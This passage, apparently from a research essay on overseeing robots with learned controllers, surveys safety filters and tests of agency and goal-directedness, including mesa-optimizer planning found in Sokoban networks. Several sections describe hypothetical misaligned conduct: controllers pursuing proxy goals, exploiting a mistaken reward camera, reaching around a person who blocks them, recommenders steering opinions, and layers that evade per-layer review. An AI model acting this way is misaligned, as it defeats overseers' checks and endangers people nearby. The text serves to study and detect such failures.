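Limits also fail when the system is wrong about its own state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers receive the full state, and warn that reconstructing it from partial observations is prone to error. Suppose the camera measures the child's distance as 0.30 metres when it is 0.18. The filter then allows an approach speed of 0.4 metres a second, but the correct maximum is 0.16. Nesti and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of mistake, because the monitor treats an unsafe state as safe. They looked for such mistakes in simulation by varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5% and found none, though they note that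 sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

Engineers can allow for a known possible error in the distance reading by subtracting it from h. Subtracting 0.05 metres lowers the maximum speed at a measured 0.30 metres from 0.4 to 0.3 metres a second, so the arm works more slowly even when the reading is right. Giving the filter its own distance sensor would also help, because a filter that shares the controller's camera will be subject to some of the same errors.

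A series of safe steps can also add up to an unsafe result. Suppose the robot may spill up to 5 millilitres on each trip to the sink. After 20 trips within that limit, the floor could have 100 millilitres of water on it, enough for someone to slip on. A barrier function applies at every instant but responds only to what its state includes, so it would need a running total of spilt water and a way to measure it. ITES limits a total instead, which can catch gradual accumulation but allows individual violations. A kitchen robot probably needs both kinds of limit, and a total that resets with each call won't catch water that builds up across calls.

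### When the controller keeps learning

If a limit doesn't depend on the controller, it isn't weakened just because the controller keeps learning while in use. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum, the switching rule depends only on the pendulum's state and which states the simple controller can recover from, so replacing the neural network would not change the rule. Similarly, a barrier filter with fixed settings caps the arm's approach at 0.4 metres a second before and after an update. One of the original uses of Simplex was to let engineers update a control system safely while it was running.

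This advantage disappears if the limit is also learned. Ahmad and colleagues' system learns settings in its barrier conditions, including the size and shape of the safety zone around each car and the equivalent of α. If training raised α from 2 to 4 in the kitchen example, the arm could approach at 0.8 metres a second instead of 0.4. In theory it would still stop at the boundary, but a late or inaccurate reading would matter more. If training shrank the safety zone, the boundary would move. Updating such a system therefore changes the limit as well as the behaviour it limits, and people need to test both.

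The margin for error under a fixed limit can shrink as the controller improves. Training that rewards speed, as RECAP does, encourages the controller to operate at the limit whenever that saves time. A sensor error that was harmless when the arm kept half a metre of clearance may then cause a collision.

Controllers can also come to depend on their limits. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum while a filter replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one. These controllers learned only from the replacements, not from their own mistakes. When tested without the filter, they proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 trials, usually after about 15 steps. Other controllers were also kept from taking unrecoverable actions during training, but they received a penalty for proposing them. They proposed none in 1,000 trials of up to 500 steps because they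 had learned that such actions were bad.

The researchers used the same idea to improve the rover during operation. Whenever the simple controller took over, the neural network kept proposing actions, which the rover didn't carry out, and learned from simulations of their effects. After about 71,000 updates, the researchers tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting positions. Runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. A limit can therefore make learning during operation safer and also supply the examples the controller needs. Since the network still proposed an unrecoverable action in eight runs, there is reason to keep the limit on after training.

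## Judging agency by behaviour and by internal search

The dispute about oversight is partly a dispute about what makes a component an agent, meaning a system that acts towards goals of its own. People who would oversee only the planner compare the carrying controller to a servomotor, which has no aims to oversee. But if the controller is an agent, someone should find out what its goals are before it works in a kitchen where they would lead it to the wrong place. A limit on the arm's speed doesn't depend on settling this question, because it works the same way whether or not the controller has goals.

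Some researchers want to use the answer in governance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores systems on features of intention, such as purpose and foresight. The protocol treats the resulting levels as thresholds for managing risk. On the purpose scale, a system at level 0 has no representation of a goal and only reacts, while a system at level 2 can maintain a goal over a short horizon. The carrying controller keeps a glass moving towards the sink for perhaps 20 seconds. That could put it at level 2, or at level 0 if the trip is a long chain of reactions. To decide, an overseer could test what the controller does or look at how it works inside.

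### Agents and devices

The behavioural tests start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. An observer who takes the intentional stance predicts it by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour.

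*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer. AlphaGo, which plays the board game go, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. On this approach, a purely reactive network can be a clear case of an agent, and the carrying controller could be one too.

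Orseau and his co-authors turn the two stances into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and predicts the actions that best serve it, with some rate of mistakes. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an agent after some moves:

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed moves under the agent descriptions, averaged over possible goals, and M_d is the corresponding probability under the device descriptions.

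The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. In another run it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, but it still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard enough to reach to make up for the detour. When the triangle followed the walls, the evidence strongly favoured the device description. A rule to turn whenever there is a wall in front predicts its path better than a desire to avoid walls, which an onlooker might attribute to it. Someone watching the robot's arm steer around the child could make the same mistake. The controller may just have a rule about obstacles, which would not stop it from tilting a hot pan above her.

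### Ten moves towards a cup

Suppose someone puts the robot in a new room and watches it reach for a cup. The hand makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, and every move shortens the path to the cup. A goal-seeking controller that sometimes makes mistakes would choose the right direction with probability 0.9. A fixed habit from the old room has no connection with where the cup is now, so it would choose that direction with probability 0.25. The ratio between the two predictions is

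(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000

An observer who began undecided should now put the odds at about 366,000 to 1 in favour of the controller seeking the cup. If the observer didn't know which of four objects the controller might be seeking, the cup would start with a quarter of the weight, and the odds would be roughly 91,000 to 1.

But a fixed habit is an easy alternative to rule out. A richer mechanical description might be "move the hand towards wherever the camera shows the cup", which involves no planning and still works in a new room. If this rule predicts each move with probability 0.8, the odds fall to (0.9 / 0.8)¹⁰, or about 3 to 1. If it predicts each move with probability 0.9, the ten moves are equally likely under both descriptions, and the answer depends entirely on how likely each description was to begin with.

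Orseau and colleagues suggest setting those starting weights by length, with each extra bit in a description halving its weight. A rule that takes five more bits to write than the goal would start at a disadvantage of 32 to 1. However, if the devices include every possible program, one of them can take any goal and work out the actions that achieve it. The length of that program then limits the advantage of describing something as an agent, however long it is observed. The researchers also consider penalising programs for computing time, but warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the penalty would not count the planning calculations in the agent descriptions. They accept that the result is a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested the method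 only in small grid worlds.

An overseer can learn more by changing the room than by adjusting the weights. Suppose a tall vase stands between the hand and the cup, so the hand has to start with three moves away from the cup. The goal-seeker makes each of these moves with probability 0.9. The camera rule moves toward the cup with probability 0.9 and in each of the other three directions with probability of about 0.033. Each move away from the cup is therefore 27 times as likely under the goal-seeker as under the camera rule, and all three together are about 20,000 times as likely.

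This difference affects how people can intervene. If someone holds out a hand to block the arm, a controller that follows the camera rule will probably keep pressing towards the cup, and a limit on force can handle that. A goal-seeking controller may instead reach around the hand.

### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two labels with a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a utility function U, which gives each outcome a value, than by guessing at random. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

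MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_U(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

- D is a decision, Pa_D is what directly influences it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options
- π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is the average over what that policy does
- π_U is a model policy that pursues U at some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible

The maximum selects the level of competence that predicts the system best, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

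In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time, and the average log-probability of its predictions is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Over ten moves with four directions each, the maximum is 10 × log 4, or about 13.9. A controller that takes the one good direction with probability 0.9 and spreads its mistakes evenly over three equally bad ones would score about 9.5.

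The score is zero for random behaviour and for any outcome the system can't affect. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a related measure, the intention quotient, which places a system's chance of bringing about an outcome on a scale from the lowest possible chance (0) to the highest (1). Suppose the chance of a spill could be anywhere from 2% to 60%, depending on how the controller moves, and the actual chance is 5%. The quotient is 0.03 / 0.58, or about 0.05, so nothing suggests the controller is aiming to spill. If the glass is already falling and the range is 97% to 99%, the controller has too little influence for its behaviour to be evidence of intention.

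MEG gives reliable avoidance the same score as reliable pursuit, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. A controller that never spills could therefore score high for "water on the floor", and an overseer would have to check whether it causes spills or avoids them.

The result also depends heavily on what people choose to measure. The carrying controller may take one glass to the sink and the next to the dishwasher. If people judged it only by where the glasses end up, it would look less goal-directed than it is, so the measurement has to include the planner's command. A system's score may also be misleadingly low if it pursues something nobody thought to measure. A controller that has learned to put glasses on shiny metal would score well for "glass in sink" in every kitchen with a steel sink, so nobody would have a reason to test for shiny metal.

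Searching over many possible goals can find one that fits a policy's behaviour better than the official goal. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where the agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the best policy's score for the official goal fell, because more policies could do well by chance. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest squares in the region, a narrower goal than the official one.

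They also prove that if a system can affect next week only through its effects on tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. Long-term aims should therefore leave traces in short-term behaviour, which could let an overseer detect them sooner.

Applying any of this to a robot arm would be difficult. The calculation requires running other policies in the same environment, and it may be intractable when there are many variables. The score also covers only the situations where people observed the system. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in one early move sends them to different parts of the environment, so a small update to a controller could change its score greatly.

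### Looking for search inside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, which must include an internal search guided by an objective, rather than by its behaviour. A purely behavioural test has trouble excluding even their example of a bottle cap, because an observer can always say its objective is to behave exactly like a bottle cap. MEG has the same problem if people measure a system against its own actions, since every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search makes a system pursue its objective coherently, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

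Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a different internal condition. On their account, a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it processes information, so a system with memory but fixed rules does not qualify. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency because a capable system can fail through bad luck, just as the best poker player can lose a hand.

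A controller that adjusts its parameters after every slip would meet this condition, but a frozen controller without memory would not, even if it searched through possible movements. It is less clear whether a frozen controller with memory would qualify, because the equations seem to exclude it but the researchers list recurrent neural networks, which have memory, among the systems that qualify. They present the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it would not show that a controller is an agent.

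### Plans inside a Sokoban network

When Hubinger and colleagues published their definition in 2019, no network was known to have learned to be this kind of optimizer without being designed as one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game and learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play.

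The researchers count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Each layer of the network they studied stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. To look for plans, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a square's numbers whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another probe predicted the player's own movements. Both did much better than probes that received only the board, which suggests that the network itself had worked out where the player and boxes would go. The predictions, when drawn on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

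The researchers then watched the network develop its routes. It extended several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels it started on an obvious route and switched to a longer one when the first proved impossible. When they made the player stand still for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, as they would if the network were using the extra time to search.

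Finally, the researchers changed the plans in levels they had built with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the stored numbers along the short route, and added a pattern pointing down the long route to the stored numbers at its start. When they did this in the network's last layer to redirect the player, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time. When they redirected a box in the same way, it did so 80.6% of the time. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the plans drive the network's actions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists largely of individual examples.

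In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Some of its stored values directly mark the squares from which a box will move in a particular direction. Learned weights extend these routes a few squares at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so that another route can take over. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels that hold routes cut the proportion of levels the network solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

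The researchers conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They also found that the network's objective differs slightly from its training reward. The network lost 0.1 points for every step during training, but the values that mark its routes don't reflect route length. It usually takes the shorter route because that one connects to the target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless in a puzzle but would be hard to notice from behaviour alone.

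It also leaves some doubt about whether the label applies, because the definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and here the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search, not from a score. The search is also unusual. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit of extra thinking time did not correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search method, has to examine.

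Plans may be especially easy to find in Sokoban, because the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board. Bush and his co-authors report some evidence of planning in another game and another type of network, but leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. These results don't show that a carrying controller plans, but they do mean that an overseer can't rule out planning just because no engineer built it in.

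### When the tests disagree

Suppose the carrying controller gets glasses to the right place in dozens of unfamiliar kitchens, but researchers find no search inside it. Like AlphaGo's network, it counts as an agent by its behaviour but not as an optimizer. An overseer who looked only for search would not examine its aims, yet it could still have learned to head for shiny metal. Overseers would need to test it with many kinds of sink to check for this. Since it has no plan to read in advance, a monitor would have to watch its movements.

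The opposite disagreement can arise in a narrow kitchen with only one sensible route to the sink. A controller that plans every trip would behave there just like one that repeats a habit, so an overseer using a behavioural test would choose the simpler mechanical description. The overseer would be unprepared if a chair blocked the way and the controller found a new route over the child's head. Blocking the usual route during testing could reveal the planning earlier.

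If researchers can decode the controller's plan, a monitor could also check each route before the arm moves, though the decoded plan may differ slightly from the plan that controls the arm. Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes also pick up signals that are only correlated with the plan. Their attempts to change the player's next move succeeded 20.7% of the time when they used a probe and 53.2% of the time when they changed the relevant channels directly.

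A controller can also look aimless because its representation of the world is wrong. If it always closes its fingers 10 centimetres to the left of the glass, it will score badly for the goal "glass in hand". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in a grid world by decoding a language model's internal map and judging its moves against that map. If the same method showed that the carrying controller was reaching exactly where it represented the glass, the overseer should fix its vision rather than its goal.

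The two kinds of test are also connected. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to environments with randomness. Broad competence is therefore evidence that a system has a world model, though the system may not use that model to search. A controller that only carries glasses may be too specialised for the theorem to apply, but one that gradually takes over longer tasks from the planner, as in HERAKLES, moves closer to meeting its conditions.

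Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such test can be objective. They argue that behavioural measures depend on prior assumptions about goals and agents, and that internal probes depend on how researchers interpret a network's internal states. The cup example supports their claim about behavioural measures, since the same ten moves gave odds of 366,000 to 1 against one mechanical description and even odds against another.

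It would therefore be risky to use the tests for agency to decide whether a controller gets any oversight. Even a controller that counts as a device on every test can put a glass on a hot hob. The tests are more useful for deciding what to check. Any learned controller needs trials in unfamiliar kitchens, and one that shows signs of planning also needs trials in which a person tries to block its way.

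## Judging agency by causes, boundaries and composition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A component can therefore do its job well by accident without being an agent. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does fit the definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

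The causal account is meant partly to correct the comparison of agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and might therefore count the rock as an agent. It requires an experiment in which someone changes the consequences of a system's actions and checks whether the system changes too, but it doesn't require anyone to find a search process inside the network.

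### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the experiment with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its actual position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its chances are:

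- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse's choice (D) affects its position (X), which affects whether it eats (U), so the causal graph is D → X → U. Each variable has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. X's mechanism is the chance of slipping, U's is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and D's is the mouse's decision rule.

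The experimenter now changes one mechanism at a time, keeps the others fixed, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. Suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse ends up where it intended only 25% of the time. Going left now gives it a 70% chance of the cheese, so the mouse learns to go left. It also learns to go left if the ice stays as it was but the cheese is usually on the left. The experimenter therefore draws arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D.

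Further checks show which of these things the mouse values for its own sake. If someone hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to either change, which shows that it had been responding because of the consequences. The procedure then labels D a decision and U a utility, and treats decisions and utilities linked in this way as belonging to one agent.

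Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph, but the proof assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, that experimenters can alter every mechanism, and that the agent can learn about each change. A real controller makes mistakes and learns slowly, so it may fail to respond to a change even though it is an agent by this definition.

### Frozen and learning controllers

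If a technician reconnects the robot's arm the wrong way round, a command to move left moves it right. A frozen carrying controller keeps sending the same commands, so the glass moves away from the sink. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is generally not an agent because it does not adapt to this kind of change. They do count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy for a differently wired arm.

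The researchers treat a thermostat in the same way. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The researchers consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

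A controller that learns in use would reverse its commands after enough failed attempts, so it passes the test after installation. With periodic retraining, as in RECAP, the answer depends on how long people watch the robot. Someone who tested only the version installed in March would not find an agent, while someone who followed the robot through several rounds of retraining until June would.

A frozen controller with memory is harder to classify. If its training included arms with different wiring, it might detect within a second that the glass was moving the wrong way and correct its commands without changing any parameters. A language-model planner with frozen parameters could also change its plan when given one sentence about the wiring. If changes like these count as adapting, the planner may be an agent while a simpler frozen controller isn't. That would support overseeing only the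 planner, but only until the controller starts learning.

The test can also help an overseer find out what retraining aims for. The overseer could retrain the carrying controller in a simulation where the camera that decides its reward mistakes the counter for the sink. If the new controller leaves glasses on the counter, the glasses' position was only a means to the reward, as the mouse's position was only a means to the cheese.

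Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposed content recommender. The system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and an earlier analysis had judged that it would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content will change the predictions, and therefore what the system learns to recommend. The system would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though its objective doesn't include their opinions.

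An output limit changes the effects of a controller's actions, so a controller that learns will probably adapt to the limit. In another of the paper's examples, a person can override an agent's decisions, and the agent's best policy generally depends on how the override works. Similarly, Phan and colleagues observed that controllers trained behind a filter came to rely on it. An overseer could check whether a controller adapts to its limit by retraining it in simulation with a stricter one and comparing the movements it proposes before and after.

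These experiments could take a lot of computing and time. Ten variations on a round of RECAP would take about 2,000 hours of computing on one chip, plus the time to collect new recordings. The method is most practical where experiments are quick and need little computing, as in software simulations.

### Parts that look harmless separately

Reinforcement learning systems often contain an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor picks the action the critic rates highest, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the reward that follows. Together they clearly seek reward, but an analyst who treated the actor as a simple mechanism would conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the world, because the critic's only objective is accuracy. The causal test avoids this mistake by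 identifying both the actor and the critic as agents. On a coarser graph, it identifies a single agent that tries to influence both the world and the reward.

A robot's planner and controller could mislead a reviewer in the same way. The planner might only choose subgoals to which the controller assigns a high chance of success, and the controller might only try to complete the subgoals it receives. A reviewer who checked each layer separately could find nothing wrong, while the robot as a whole drifted towards whichever tasks were easiest to complete.

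The test counts agents less reliably when they share a goal. In a game where a person and a robot have the same utility, it wrongly groups them as one agent, an error the researchers hope to correct in later work. In Dayan and Hinton's system, a manager and its sub-manager have different rewards and would count as two agents. FeUdal Networks also give the Worker a share of the environment's reward, and under the same rule even a small share would make the Worker and the Manager count as one agent. An overseer shouldn't conclude from this that the two layers can't conflict.

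### Where the agent ends

All these tests require someone to decide what belongs to the system. An alternative would be to find the boundary in the physics. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, starts with a simple universe that follows the same laws everywhere and asks which patterns in it could be agents. Biehl follows earlier work in defining agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. In the thesis, an entity is a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable.

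Suppose the robot's fingers are closed 10% of the time and a glass is in the air 5% of the time. If these events were unrelated, they would coincide 0.5% of the time. If they actually coincide 4% of the time, each makes the other eight times as probable, so they may be parts of one entity. A pattern counts as an entity only if its parts make each other more probable in this way, however we divide it. The entity's boundary may not match the one an engineer would draw, since it could include a glass while the robot is holding it.

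Following patterns across time also helps establish identity. When two similar moving shapes collide in a simulated world, a method that examines one moment at a time can't determine which shape, if either, survived. Updating a controller similarly raises the question of whether it is still the one that people tested. But computing Biehl's measure for a large system would require significant approximations, and even soap bubbles qualify as entities. The thesis formally defines action and perception but not the pursuit of goals, so an overseer can't use it to determine whether a controller is an agent.

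Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid a choice of this kind. They start from an account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which they present as four requirements:

- The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
- It is the source of its own actions.
- It has goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its environment.
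- It adapts what it does in pursuit of those goals.

A system must meet all four conditions to be an agent. (The 2009 account combines the last two.) Abel and colleagues argue that checking any of the four requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the full set of choices a reference frame.

People can draw an agent's boundary in many places. In a neural network, they could include all the layers or only the last few, and this choice may change quantities such as the best policy. For π0.7, an engineer could draw the boundary around the whole model or only around the action expert. In the second case, the part that processes images and text would belong to the action expert's environment.

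Whether a system counts as the source of its actions depends on which variables people include in the causal graph. Kenton and colleagues show this with a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and the accuracy of its readings. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is the decision. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different thermometer would have been built for a different temperature scale. Similarly, leaving out the planner's command can make the controller's movement look like the original decision.

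Whether a system has goals also depends on how people choose to describe it. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as wanting 20 degrees, and any behaviour is consistent with a system that values every outcome equally. People need some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful. Adaptation depends on a similar choice. A frozen controller could count as adapting because it gives different outputs for different inputs, or as following a fixed rule because it always gives the same output for the same input. This is why the frozen controller with memory was hard to classify.

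Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and don't yet have a formal definition of a frame. Kagan and colleagues object that the view makes agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a developer and a regulator could each choose a frame that gives the answer they want.

Relative facts can still be objective. The speed of the robot's arm also depends on a frame of reference, and anyone who wants to prevent a collision should measure it relative to the child, not the floor. Once people agree on the frame, the speed isn't a matter of opinion. The comparison is limited, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has such rules for agency. But it suggests that an overseer can choose the frame by asking what harm they want to prevent.

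Kagan and colleagues' own condition is that a system's activity must change the rules by which it processes information, and applying it also requires choosing a particular system. They acknowledge that boundaries become fuzzy when one system operates inside another. They also classify a system by the most complex processing it contains, so a robot with one learning controller would meet the condition even if its planner and all its other controllers were frozen.

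The table applies the causal test to a robot whose wiring someone has reversed. The robot has a frozen language-model planner and a memoryless controller that its developer retrains every month.

| Inside the line | What would happen | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed controller | It repeats the same commands and the glass goes the wrong way | No |
| Controller and monthly retraining | The next version reverses its commands | Yes |
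| Planner | It may read about the failures and order the opposite destination | Yes, if a change within a prompt counts as adapting |
| Planner and installed controller | The glass may reach the sink because of the planner's new order | Yes, on the same condition |

### Agents made of agents

If the controller, the planner and the whole robot can each count as an agent, people need a way to describe how they relate. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues for a mathematical theory of such arrangements in a published conversation with the language model Claude. It is often useful to treat both a corporation and its departments, or a state and its citizens, as having beliefs and goals. Kulveit uses this usefulness as a working test for a higher-level agent, but has no satisfactory answer to what separates one from a group of agents that merely happen to be together.

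Kulveit wants a theory that represents every level by the same kind of mathematical object. It should let levels have different beliefs and have goals about one another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when knowledge about conflict and cooperation was scattered across military strategy, gambling and board games. The theory might eventually define what it means for a whole to treat its parts kindly, or for an AI system to resolve conflicts between objectives it learned in training. So far it is a research proposal with no results that an overseer could use.

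A commenter on Kulveit's post sketches how the mathematics might begin, defining a decision as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. If two agents each flip a fair coin to choose heads or tails, each may have a good reason to do so, as in matching pennies, where an opponent can exploit a predictable choice. The pair has no such reason, because it could have chosen any of the combined results directly, and the average of those results is never better than the best one. Under this definition, each agent's decision can be intentional even though the pair's is not.

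Something similar could happen with the kitchen robot. Suppose the controller has learned to put glasses on shiny metal, and the planner keeps sending them back to the ceramic sink. Each layer would behave as if it had a goal, while the robot as a whole would carry the same glass back and forth.

Another commenter thinks this approach is inefficient. The commenter argues that computer scientists like to describe the mind as a collection of agents, but neuroscientists find the idea much less useful. The commenter expects the first very capable AI agents to have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, none of which behaves much like an agent. Steve Byrnes takes a similar view of the brain. He distinguishes a learning subsystem from a steering subsystem, and argues that neither is a self-contained agent with goals. If the steering subsystem were one, we would have to say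 that it wants people to eat and that someone taking Ozempic is thwarting its desire.

The sceptics are probably right about most controllers today. Describing a balancing network as an employee with its own ambitions wouldn't help predict a fall. But even if the sceptics are right, a component could still have harmful tendencies, and a controller may not stay simple as it takes over longer tasks from the planner.

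In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) extend the causal definition of agency into a scale with three parts: how a system generates actions, represents their outcomes, and adapts. On the last two, they rate a robotic gripper that updates its own grasping policy higher than a language model. The gripper can represent what its force does to an object and can change its parameters after a failure, whereas they say the language model represents only correlations and adapts only to its context. Newer language models may deserve a higher rating, but the comparison shows that a controller isn't necessarily the less agentic layer.

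The paper also says that tools have no agency, because something else must call them with well-defined parameters. The carrying controller fits both descriptions, since the planner calls it and it can update its grip. Its rating therefore depends on whether people describe what it can do or the role it plays.

Miehling and colleagues focus more on the whole system, which can have more agency than any of its parts. When one agent sets a subgoal for another, the pair has some freedom to choose its own goals, even if each agent can choose only how to pursue the goal it was given. As the chain of subgoals gets longer, the person's original instruction constrains each new subgoal less. Another agent could monitor the subgoals, but someone would then have to oversee that agent too.

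### Acting for someone else

People also need to know whom an agent is acting for. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it has perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a sense of what matters in the current situation, given its commitments and the people it serves. A system that lacks any of these may still carry out commands. A system with all five is a delegated agent if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorisation that they can revoke, and an autonomous agent if nobody does.

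The carrying controller would probably fall below the minimum, because it has little sense of what matters to the family. The robot as a whole might qualify as a delegated agent. The family would then be its principal, the people it acts for, even though the planner gives the controller its tasks.

Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership, which is the power to keep a system running or shut it down. This distinction matters when the controller runs on another company's servers. The family could withdraw the robot's permission to carry glasses, but the company might be the only one able to switch off the controller. Ferreira's framework is theoretical, with no experiments reported, but it makes clear that people still need to know who answers for a component even when it isn't an agent.

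### A threshold for overseers

An overseer might want a rule that applies extra checks to any component above some level of agency. Ferreira's minimum is hard to use for this because each element need only be present "at least in part", and people could disagree about how much is enough. Miehling and colleagues' scale has no cut-off. Kulveit's test depends on whether treating a component as an agent is useful, which may become clear only after people have worked with it.

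The causal test comes closest because it specifies an experiment with an observable result, but its weakness is that the answer depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A company that retrained its controller every week could install 52 versions in a year and truthfully say that none was an agent, since each stayed frozen until it was replaced. Counting everything that shaped a component would fix this, but then the thermostat, taken together with its designers, would also count as an agent, as would almost anything else that people have carefully designed.

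One workable compromise is to count only the processes that can still change the component after installation. An ordinary thermostat and a controller that nobody will update would then fall below the threshold. A controller that learns in use, or that its developer retrains on recordings from people's homes, would be above it. An overseer could often apply this rule using the system's design documents, without running the full causal experiment.

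This threshold identifies components whose aims may change during use, but not those whose aims were already wrong when they arrived. A controller that learned to put glasses on shiny metal and was then permanently frozen would fall below the threshold, so an overseer would have to find that fault by testing the controller or examining how its developer trained it.

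## Whether the planner can see a controller fail

Tests before installation may find faults already present in a controller. Once the robot is at work, anyone who oversees only the planner relies on it to detect controller failures. Evidence of a failure therefore has to reach the planner while there is still time to act.

### Between one look and the next

Suppose the planner checks the scene eight times a second while the controller sends 1,000 motor commands a second, as the lowest layer of Helix 02 does. The controller sends 125 commands between checks. A hand moving at 0.8 metres a second travels 10 centimetres in that time.

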